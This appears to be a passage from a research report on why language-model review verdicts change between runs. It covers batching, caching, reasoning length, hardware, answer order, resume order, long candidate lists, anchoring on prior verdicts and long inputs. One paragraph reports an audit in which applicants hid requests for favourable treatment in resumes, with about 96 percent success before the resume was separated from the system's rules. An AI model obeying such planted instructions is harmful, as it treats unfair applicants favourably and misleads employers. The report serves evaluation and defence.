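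Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, but then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". By the 1,000th token there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the company switched to batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

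Suzuki's experiment shows that rounding can change a verdict, which the birthplace experiment doesn't, because both versions of the birthplace are true. Suzuki sent the 70 requests about glucose meters to open models on a single server, five times each, from eight senders at once. The two conditions differed only in whether batch invariance was on. The table shows how many requests had any difference between their five runs.

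| Open model | Batch invariance | Requests | Full text | Cited passages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 70 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 57 | 50 | 24 | 4 |

This is the best direct evidence that batching can change a review verdict. With batch invariance off, about 7 percent of verdicts changed for both models. That is within the range Suzuki found for commercial deployments, so ordinary arithmetic on a shared server could produce flip rates of that size without random sampling. This doesn't show that arithmetic is the main cause in those deployments, because they run other models, most with random sampling, under loads outsiders can't see.

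Providers probably tolerate the problem partly because fixing it slows their systems. Batch invariance made Suzuki's run take 18 percent longer. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a faster alternative, a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced its whole batch onto slower software and cut the server's output by 56 percent.

Caching can also change the arithmetic. To save work, a server may store its calculations for the beginning of a long prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. Thinking Machines Lab explains that some software adds up the stored and new numbers separately, which changes the order of addition.

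Suzuki's results for Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's own interface fit this explanation well. The texts of two same-day runs differed 0.2 percent of the time when neither run had used the cache, and 99.8 percent of the time when exactly one had. The two verdicts matched in every pair. Suzuki did not deliberately switch the cache on and off, so this is a correlation, but a gap that large is hard to explain in other ways. The OpenAI deployments showed no such pattern.

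### Long reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers generates far more tokens, and each is another chance for rounding to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 100-token answer would then diverge about 1 percent of the time, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning about 63 percent of the time. Once two runs diverge, they continue from different text, so further differences no longer depend on rounding.

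Yuan and colleagues measured this on small open models at temperature zero, using twelve set-ups that varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave different responses across set-ups to more than 90 percent of the problems in one math set. When the same model calculated in a 32-bit format, which rounds much more finely, its responses differed on only 2.2 percent of the problems.

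Accuracy varied as well as wording. On problems from AIME, a high-school math contest, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, compared with just under 2 for a non-reasoning model of the same size. The contest set has only 30 problems, so a single answer changing from right to wrong moves accuracy by more than 3 points. It is still plausible that the reasoning model is less consistent, and Atil and colleagues likewise found that longer outputs went with less stable answers.

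Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* tells developers to control determinism through the model's thinking level or a fixed output format instead of the temperature. The guide doesn't specify whether more or less thinking makes answers more deterministic, so it doesn't settle whether a reviewer should turn reasoning down.

Eight of the fourteen commercial deployments let a customer reduce reasoning below the default. Suzuki sent these eight the same 70 requests again at the lowest setting, and the number of requests with a changed verdict rose in seven of them.

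| Model | Route | Changed verdicts, default reasoning | Changed verdicts, least reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's own | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's own | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's own | 13 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 20 |
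| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's own | 14 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft Azure | 18 | 43 |

Some of Luna's changes are again missing answers, but OpenAI's interface produced only 24 of these over two days, too few to explain a rise of 28 requests on the first day alone. Suzuki ran the two conditions on different days, so something else may have changed in between, but that is unlikely to have moved seven deployments in the same direction. Suzuki also asked for a fixed output format in both conditions, as Google advises, and this did not prevent the changes.

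The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Longer reasoning makes two texts more likely to diverge, but different texts can still end in the same verdict. A model that compares the relevant studies before it answers may reach the same conclusion whichever study it considers first. Without reasoning, the label comes first, so the verdict depends on a single token. This explanation is a guess, and Suzuki doesn't offer one. Still, turning reasoning down to get more consistent verdicts looks like a mistake on current models.

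### A different system under the same name

Identical requests can also produce different answers because the system running the model has changed between them. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, list unannounced model updates among the causes of variation, along with sampling, rounding and expert routing. Expert routing is the step in some models that sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network.

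Hardware alone can change a verdict. Suzuki ran the company's own review system on one type of GPU and then on Nvidia's H100, with the same software and settings. Of the 650 items where the model received exactly the same prompt both times, 30 got a different verdict. Both types of GPU were consistent. For example, a second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly when run eleven days later. A provider that runs one model on several types of chip could therefore return different verdicts depending on which chip handles the request, even if every chip is perfectly consistent.

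A software setting had a smaller effect. Servers divide long prompts into chunks, and Suzuki lowered the limit on how much text the server could process in one step. This changed nothing when the server handled one request at a time, but with eight at once, the verdict differed from the original on six of 776 items in one run and eight in another, even with batch invariance on. The requests had to share the smaller limit, so how the server divided each prompt depended on which other requests were waiting.

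Sometimes the model itself changes. During Suzuki's study, Google's interface began answering requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash, while on Google's Agent Platform the same requests still went to the older model. Google had announced the switch in its release notes, and each response included the version that produced it, so customers who checked could have noticed. The overnight change in Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts came with no such notice.

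A product that uses retrieval-augmented generation may give the model different text for an identical request, because the search step can return different passages. When Suzuki rebuilt a search index from identical data in Elasticsearch, a common search program, the top six passages changed for three of 33 questions.

### What a customer can tell from outside

A customer who sees a verdict change usually cannot find out why, because random sampling, a busier server and a different chip all look the same from outside: the same request gets two different answers. Suzuki measured the commercial deployments from the outside and does not attribute their variation to any cause.

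A changed verdict did not come from random sampling if the request set the temperature to zero and the provider documents that the model applies that setting. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero without reasoning and still changed four verdicts through Anthropic's interface. The remaining possible causes are the arithmetic and a change in the system. If the two responses list different model versions, the new version is the most likely cause. If the versions match, the hardware or the serving software may still have changed.

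Patterns over many runs are more informative than a single changed answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignores the temperature setting and reasons on every call, yet through Google's interface it returned identical text in all five of a day's runs for 56 of the 70 requests. Fresh random draws would very rarely reproduce a comment of two or three sentences exactly, so Google's system probably applied the fixed seed that Suzuki sent. The overnight change therefore looks more like a change in the system than chance.

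GPT-6 Astra accepted the same seed, but its text still varied on all 70 requests. OpenAI may apply the seed loosely, or rounding may have changed the hidden reasoning, but the responses don't show which.

Researchers can also measure the leftover randomness without knowing its source. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) expresses it as the temperature at which an otherwise ideal system would vary by the same amount. Researchers can use this temperature to compare providers, but batching, caching or mixed hardware could each produce the same value.

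If the model and its input have not changed, a verdict that flips between runs already had a real chance of going either way, whether a random draw or a rounding error caused the flip. The evidence in the file may still favor one verdict, because in a long chain of reasoning the flip can start with a near-tie between two ordinary words, thousands of tokens before the model reaches the question it has to decide.

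## Does the verdict depend on the order of the material and on what else is in the request?

Rearranging a request can change the verdict even when the question and the evidence stay the same. How often this happens depends on what is moved. Large models usually find a fact wherever it appears among twenty documents, but they can change their choice between two similar candidates when the order of the candidates is swapped.

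Four things in a review request can be arranged in different orders: the permitted answers (such as Satisfied, Not satisfied and Cannot determine), the source documents, the job applicants when a request compares them, and the questions when a request asks several about one contract.

When a language model processes a token, it can draw only on that token and the ones before it. If it is comparing two resumes, it therefore processes the first without any information about the second, but can use the first when processing the second. Swapping the resumes changes the calculation, and nothing in the model's design guarantees the same verdict, so the model has to learn in training that the order is irrelevant.

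Order can also matter for different reasons in each arrangement. When answer options are labeled with letters or numbers, a model may favor a label regardless of the option it stands for. A document that contains the answer is the right one wherever it appears, but a model comparing two candidates has no answer to find until it has processed both. When a request contains several questions, earlier answers can affect later ones. If a model writes seventeen verdicts in a row, the first sixteen are part of the text from which it generates the last.

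### Answer options and source documents

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the accuracy of eight models changed with the position of the correct answer option or the relevant document. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. For documents, they gave each model 20 texts, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that text from first place to fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last. In both tests they measured the gap between a model's accuracy at its best position and at its worst.

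With 20 English documents, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.1 percentage points. In Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, its gap was between 1.2 and 2.7 points. DeepSeek-V4, the largest model in the study, had a gap of 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. Most models did slightly better when the key document was at the beginning or end than in the middle, and this effect matters more in very long files.

Some of this variation may be noise. The study used 500 questions per language, so a two-point gap is about ten questions. The best and worst of five scores will also usually differ, even if position has no effect.

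The order of answer options produced larger gaps, especially in small models. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57 points lower when the correct answer was at B than when it was at A. GPT-5.2's gap on the English questions ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap for most models and cut DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5 points.

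Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position effects. This rests on two models from one company, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had little position effect to remove. Reasoning is still a plausible explanation for the reduced effect. The researchers examined 65 document questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two-thirds of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one.

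One frontier model, GPT-5.2, was a large exception. Its gap was 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions, compared with 3.6 on English questions with the same prompt. A company that tested the model only in English would have missed the larger gap.

The document results are probably optimistic for professional review, because the other 19 texts were random and irrelevant. A regulatory file can contain several documents on nearly the same subject, such as the precision and interference studies in the glucose-meter case. The study also compares overall accuracy at each position, which can hide changes in individual answers.

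### Two resumes, two orders

The effect was much larger when models compared job applicants. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with 14 resumes, each matched to a different job. They edited each one by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave them 210 resumes with a known ranking by strength within each job. Four open models then compared pairs of resumes in both orders.

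All four models chose the stronger resume more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues report a difference of 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger resume came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker resume was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties.

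The same thing happened when the models ranked four resumes presented in each of the 24 possible orders. The strongest resume did best when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top. Ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, since it would be unlikely to favor the same position in four different models. If a company gave such a system its applicants in alphabetical order, people with names late in the alphabet would have an advantage.

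These results seem to contradict the small gaps that Li and colleagues found. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4 appears in both studies. It had a gap of less than three points when it searched English documents, but it showed one of the two large order effects reported for resumes.

One possible explanation is that order has little effect when a question has a single findable answer, but can affect a comparison of close candidates. The hiring audit offers some support for this. When Roy and colleagues asked about each qualification in a single resume, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the missing required ones 87 percent of the time. The model could usually find the difference between two resumes, so it probably had trouble weighing one against the other. MiniMax-M3 identified only 26 percent, so its comparisons may well have failed earlier, at finding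 the difference.

The multiple-choice results also fit. Exam options are a kind of candidate, and DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger with them than with English documents until the prompt told it to work through the question first. GPT-5.2's result in Chinese doesn't fit, because that prompt also asked the model to work step by step.

### Up to 160 candidates

Even when a question has only one right answer, a long list of candidates can affect the model's verdict. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with exactly one correct candidate and increased the number of candidates from 5 to 160. One task used MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records, and asked for the right diagnosis.

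Accuracy fell as the list grew. On the medical task, the small model Phi-4-mini fell from 85 percent with five candidates to 9 percent with 160. GPT-5.4 fell much less, from 98.5 to 77.5 percent, but dropped to 49 percent when Lin and colleagues extended the list to 640.

The open models also increasingly chose from the top of the list. With 160 possible diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81 percent of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B made 46 percent, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The preference persisted when Lin and colleagues numbered the candidates in reverse, so the models were not simply favoring low numbers.

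A further experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how this happens. They identified the wrong candidate that a model rated highest, then inserted the correct one at different points in the list. The later the correct candidate appeared, the more often the model still chose the wrong one.

A longer list also means a longer prompt, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding candidates. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, this barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, whereas going from 5 to 160 candidates lowered it by 33 points. On the medical task, the irrelevant text lowered the model's accuracy by 8.5 points. The added text was also only about half as long as a prompt with 160 candidates, so length may explain part of the drop. But when the same model chose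 within small groups and then among the winners, its accuracy with 160 candidates rose by about 20 points on both tasks. This suggests that comparing many candidates at once is a large part of the problem.

Whether the model has to compare candidates is therefore a better guide to order effects than whether the question has one right answer. Reordering the material is fairly unlikely to change the verdict on a requirement that one passage settles, but it is more likely to change a shortlist, even if everyone would agree on who belongs at the top.

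### No universal favorite position

The hiring audit found that models favored the last of two or four resumes, while Lin and colleagues found that models favored the first part of a long list. The studies used different models, tasks and list lengths, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

Even a single model can favor different positions on different tasks. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return a decision instead of text. One of them, Jev, also appeared in the contract study. It picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without an explanation or visible reasoning.

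Agrawal and Mamidi asked the models to choose the funnier of two texts, the more helpful of two responses and the better of two summaries. They swapped the positions and the letter labels separately to show whether a model favors a position or a label. Perplexity Decider favored the first text by 4.6 percentage points in probability when judging humor, but favored the second by 4.4 points when judging helpfulness. Jev favored the second text on all three tasks, by up to 6.1 points.

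The position of a candidate had almost no effect on Clef Flash's verdicts, but its letter label did. The model favored the label A by 8.6 points for humor and the label B by 8.2 points for summaries. If a test always labeled the first candidate A and the second B, this label effect would look like a position effect. Because the favored label changed between tasks, it would also be a mistake to measure the direction of the effect on one task and use it to correct the results of another.

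### Seventeen questions about one contract

The best evidence on the order of questions comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose study of non-disclosure agreements uses a public dataset called ContractNLI. Each contract comes with the same 17 statements for the model to judge. Zhang and colleagues picked one statement from each of 30 contracts and kept it fixed while they changed the rest of the request:

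- In condition A, the request contains only the chosen statement.
- In condition B, it contains all 17 statements but asks for a verdict only on the chosen one.
- In condition C, it asks for verdicts on all 17, with the chosen one first.
- In condition D, it asks for all 17, with the chosen one last.

Each of ten models received every request three times. Comparing A with B tests whether the presence of other questions affects the verdict, comparing B with C tests whether answering them does, and comparing C with D tests whether the order of the answers does.

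The table totals the changes over these three steps. Its last two columns give the pairwise disagreement between runs from neighboring conditions and between repeats of the same request, calculated from the counts Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong label | Disagreement between conditions | Disagreement between plain repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
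| Jev | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 9 | 0 | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 10 | 0 | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 | 12 | 2 | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 9 | 4 | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 16 | 13 | 3 | 12.1% | 11.0% |
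| Qwen-3.5-9B | 18 | 16 | 0 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

In total, 207 verdicts changed. Of these, 102 went from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong, a net gain of only twelve right answers. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the arrangement hardly mattered.

Sometimes a model makes as many new mistakes as corrections. Between conditions B and C, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected three answers, made three new mistakes and switched one wrong label for another, so it had 75 right answers out of 90 both times. The nine changes by Qwen-3.5-4B described in the first section were four corrections, four new mistakes and one switch between wrong labels.

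Across all ten models, verdicts differed 7.7 percent of the time between runs from neighboring conditions, compared with 4.4 percent between repeats of an identical request. More than half of the changes would therefore probably have happened without any rearrangement. This is especially clear for Terra and the two Qwen models, which were nearly as inconsistent when nothing changed. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts rarely differed on an identical request but differed six times as often across conditions.

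These figures come from only 30 items, and one item can contribute several changes. For example, Luna's eleven changes between C and D came from four items.

### Which answer comes first

The largest single fall in accuracy came from changing the order of the answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give its verdict on the chosen statement last instead of first, it got twelve answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected two earlier mistakes. Its accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 23 points.

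Zhang and colleagues also ran the four conditions on ten other contracts, with three statements from each. On these contracts, moving the answer from first to last changed only three of Haiku's 90 verdicts, but including the other statements in the request cut its accuracy from 88 to 78 percent. Different changes affected Haiku's verdicts on different contracts, so neither result supports a general rule, such as putting the most important question first.

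GPT-5.6 Terra's results show that such changes are hard to interpret. Terra always returned its 17 verdicts in alphabetical order of their identifiers, whatever order the request specified. For one contract, the chosen statement was that the recipient may share some confidential information with some employees. Terra's verdict was "not mentioned", which matches the annotation, when the request put this statement first, and "contradiction" when the request put it last. The verdict was fifteenth in the output both times. The wording of the instruction may have caused the change, but Terra's verdicts also varied enough when the same request was repeated that this could be chance.

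Jev's verdicts did not change between C and D. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, says it produces its probabilities in parallel rather than one after another. If so, an earlier answer cannot become part of the input to a later one. Jev's stability came with lower accuracy. On a larger set of 2,091 verdicts, it was right 77 percent of the time, while the seven commercial language models ranged from 79 to 83 percent.

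### Shuffling the questions or splitting them up

Zhang and colleagues used another 30 contracts to test whether the order of the questions affects the verdicts. They asked each model all 17 questions about a contract in a single request, repeated the request unchanged, and then sent it again with the questions shuffled. Each round produced 510 verdicts per model.

For nine of the ten models, shuffling the material changed more verdicts than repeating the request unchanged did. Shuffling changed 5.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts, and repetition changed 2.9 percent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 5.9 and 3.1 percent. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, at 0.8 percent for both. Each figure comes from a single shuffle or a single repeat, so small differences, such as Terra's 7.3 and 6.5 percent, are weak evidence that order matters.

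The two Qwen models ran in this test at a temperature of zero without reasoning. Neither changed a verdict when the same request was repeated, so both would have looked perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated requests. After the shuffle, Qwen-3.5-4B changed 16 percent of its verdicts and Qwen-3.5-9B changed 10 percent. The 9B model's 51 changed verdicts lowered its number of right answers by one.

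A reviewer can ask all the questions at once or one at a time. When Zhang and colleagues split the 17 questions into separate requests, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 68 of its 510 verdicts, compared with 14 when they repeated the original request. Of the 68 changes, 30 were from wrong to right, 29 from right to wrong, and nine from one wrong label to another.

Luna's total score was almost the same in both arrangements, but it made different mistakes. With separate requests instead of the joint one, it correctly recognized fewer statements that the contract supports (237 out of 280, down from 261), but more that the contract contradicts (41 out of 48, up from 34) and more that the contract does not mention (124 out of 182, up from 106). A lawyer looking for conflicts with company policy might therefore prefer separate requests, while one confirming that standard protections are present might prefer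 the joint request.

Splitting changes several things at once, including the length of the answer and the number of other questions in the request. The same problem affects the earlier comparison between screening abstracts in one file and in batches. The researchers tried to separate these factors with conditions A to D.

### Twelve identical requests against twelve varied ones

A model has more chances to change its verdict in twelve runs across four arrangements than in three runs of a single arrangement. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same number of runs in both conditions.

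They used the original 30 items and four of the models. For each item, they made two sets of twelve requests. The first set repeated the same request in condition B, and the second had three requests in each of the four conditions. They collected new answers for both sets on the same day and mixed the sets in random order, so that a change in the service would affect both equally.

| Model | Same verdict in all 12 runs, identical requests | Same verdict in all 12 runs, varied requests | Right in all 12 runs, identical | Right in all 12 runs, varied | Accuracy, identical | Accuracy, varied |
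|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 24 | 23 | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 25 | 23 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 | 20 | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 24 | 22 | 82.5% | 85.3% |

The clearest evidence that rearrangement itself affects verdicts comes from Claude Sonnet 5. It gave the same verdict every time on 29 items when the requests were identical, but on only 23 when they varied, a drop of 20 percentage points (interval 7 to 37). The differences for the other three models are small enough that they could be due to chance. All four models were consistently correct on one or two fewer items when the requests varied, but none of these drops is statistically clear by itself.

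Sonnet's accuracy nevertheless went up slightly. It gave the same wrong verdict twelve times on five items when the requests were identical, but on only one item when they varied. Some of its repeated errors therefore depended on how the request was arranged.

The control compares condition B with a mixture of all four conditions, so it doesn't identify which change caused the extra variation. It does rule out the possibility that Sonnet varied more only because it had more opportunities to vary.

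### Other people's opinions in the request

Requests often contain text besides the question and the evidence, and this text can affect a verdict more than reordering does. Agrawal and Mamidi gave models pairs of short humorous texts, such as jokes, with a note on each stating that 80 percent of previous readers had preferred one and 20 percent the other. They told the models to judge only the texts. Swapping the notes changed Perplexity Decider's choice on 40 percent of the pairs, while repeating the same request changed it on at most 0.08 percent.

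Perplexity Decider's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, yet they still followed the majority opinion, so repeatability should not be treated as evidence of independence. Professional verdicts may be less easily swayed than judgments of humor, which are a matter of taste.

The person who submits a document can also change the verdict by hiding instructions in it. Roy and colleagues hid requests for favorable treatment in resumes. They found that clearly separating the resume from the system's own rules in the prompt could cut the requests' success rate from about 96 percent to below 6 percent.

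In the same audit, surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes had no statistically significant overall effect on scores compared with other surnames. Some individual scores did differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same resume 55 out of 100 with one surname and 78 with another. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases after seeing the results, and in other cases the difference went the opposite way, so ordinary variation between runs might explain the differences.

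### Earlier verdicts left in the context

Review systems often work in stages. One model screens a document and a second checks the result, or a document is reviewed again after a revision. If the request still contains the earlier verdict, the new verdict may not be independent of it.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this with eight models, all now old, and 20 fixed texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained no history, a second included a note that the text was a revision, and a third also included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

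Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained the full history. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

On one creative-writing task that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, a previous score of 1 in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score about as much as a previous score of 3.9. The model usually gave the text a 5 when the prompt included no history, and a 4 when it included any of four failing scores. On a summarization task, however, the model's scores were higher when the previous score was higher.

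The same researchers tested GPT-4.1 on real messages from a compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. On 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 22 percent of the time when the prompt gave no history, but only 11 percent when it included the wrong label. Saying only that the message was being reviewed again made almost no difference.

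On another 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent. Of the 167 messages it had labeled correctly without the history, it switched 17 to the wrong label it was given.

The prompt with the earlier verdict also contained the attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict. Still, it seems unlikely that the attempt number alone led the model to that particular wrong label. Giving weight to an earlier judgment isn't obviously irrational, because nobody told the model that the judgment was random, and a human reviewer might do the same. But it makes the second verdict a poor check on the first. Someone who asks for another opinion in the same conversation may have this problem without noticing, since the first answer is still part of the text the model reads.

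Warning the model to ignore the history removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not help on the summarization task, where the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. A system that doesn't need the earlier verdict can avoid the problem by leaving it out of the request.

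## Does a verdict become less reliable deep in a long file?

Language models make more mistakes as a file gets longer, especially on questions that require them to combine scattered facts or determine that something is missing. It is much less clear whether their verdicts also become less repeatable. Almost all research on long inputs measures accuracy, and a model that misjudges a long file may misjudge it the same way every time.

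Adding 200 pages to the file on a glucose meter makes the file longer, may push the page that settles the question deeper into it, and may add studies that look relevant but aren't. Each of these changes could lead to a wrong verdict, and many tests make two or three of them at once.

### Length, depth and distractors

An experimenter can isolate the effect of length by adding unrelated text while keeping the question and the evidence the same. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used this design on 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The better models did well even on the dissimilar pairs when the text was short, so the questions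 were not too hard in themselves.

To isolate the effect of depth, experimenters keep the length the same and move the evidence. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on this effect, found that models were most accurate when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input and least accurate when it was in the middle. Chroma tested its hidden sentence in 11 positions and found no notable difference, though it limits this conclusion to its own simple task.

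The third effect comes from distractors, which are passages on the right subject that do not answer the question. Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave a professor's advice, and another gave advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text.

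When distractors were present, the Claude models tended to report that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a document review, failing to find an answer would lead to an unnecessary "Cannot determine", but the reviewer would at least know to keep looking. A confident wrong answer would give the reviewer a wrong verdict with a plausible quotation.

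Distractors are probably the most common of the three problems in professional files, because these files repeat the same vocabulary for different purposes. In the glucose-meter case, whichever study the requirement refers to, the other is a distractor.

The models Chroma tested are now old, and Chroma works on retrieval technology, which becomes more valuable if models cannot handle long inputs. But newer work from other groups also finds that accuracy falls as inputs get longer.

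### The dip in the middle

In 2026, some models still did worse with information in the middle of the input. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, compared Jev, which picks from a fixed list of answers, with two models that generate text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. They used questions from BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in long texts, with inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. For each question, they recorded which fifth of the text held the sentence containing the answer.

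All three models did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4 percent. Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers therefore does not solve the problem, because the model still has to find the evidence before it can choose.

Duan and colleagues sorted existing questions by position instead of moving the same sentence around, so each group contains different questions. That probably matters little with a task this uniform. The inputs were also fairly short, as 16,000 tokens is about 56,000 characters at Anthropic's ratio. A dip in the middle can evidently occur in inputs much shorter than current models accept.

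Other tests find a smaller effect or none. In the 20-document test from the previous section, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only about two points between the best and worst positions for the evidence. The size of the drop seems to depend on the model and the task. None of these tests involved a current frontier model and evidence placed at different points across several hundred thousand tokens.

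### How much accuracy models lose

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how model performance declines as inputs get longer. It tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, with tasks that included finding information, answering questions about documents, reading code and remembering long conversations. It gave each model one score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and another for the full range.

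The score for the full range was 24.3 percent lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5 percent, and a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, at 60.5 percent. Models that reason before answering generally lost less, but Huang and colleagues treat this only as a correlation, since differences in training or in how much text the models could generate might also explain it.

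The average loss is hard to interpret, because the scores are not measurements at a single length. To get a score for one kind of task, Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy against length and took the average height of the curve:

score = Σ (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (Lₙ − L₀)

where L₀ to Lₙ are the tested lengths and sᵢ is the accuracy at length Lᵢ. Since the lengths double at each step, almost 90 percent of the full-range score comes from inputs longer than 128,000 tokens.

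Huang and colleagues then combined the results for three groups of tasks into an overall score. One group used documents at their original length, so its result was the same for both ranges, and the overall figure of 24.3 percent probably understates the effect of length on the other two. However, the effect may be exaggerated for some models, because they cut text from the middle of any input that was longer than a model could accept. The model may then have failed because it never received the evidence.

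The losses also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.2's score for finding information fell from 88 to 47 when the range extended to 1 million tokens, and its score for answering questions from documents fell from 75 to 31. It still scored 98 at learning to classify text from examples in the prompt. A company that relied on that score would be misled about how well the model reviews documents.

More recent models still lose accuracy at 1 million tokens. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports GraphWalks results from the system card that Anthropic (2026) published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In this test, the model receives a long list of links between points and has to trace them. Its F1 score reaches 100 only if it returns all the right points and no wrong ones.

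When asked to follow links outward from a starting point, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. When asked only to name the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with 1 million tokens. Mythos 5 could therefore find information in a very long input but had more trouble linking several findings together.

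In GraphWalks, a longer input also contains a larger network to search, so the test does not isolate the effect of length. Chroma makes the same criticism. Comparing the two tasks at 1 million tokens avoids most of this problem and is also more relevant to document review.

### Finding a sentence is not reviewing a file

A reviewer can rarely reach a verdict from one sentence. To decide whether a contract limits the supplier's liability, a lawyer may have to read the liability clause, the definitions it relies on, a list of exceptions and a later amendment. A model that misses the amendment can quote the original clause accurately and still reach the wrong verdict.

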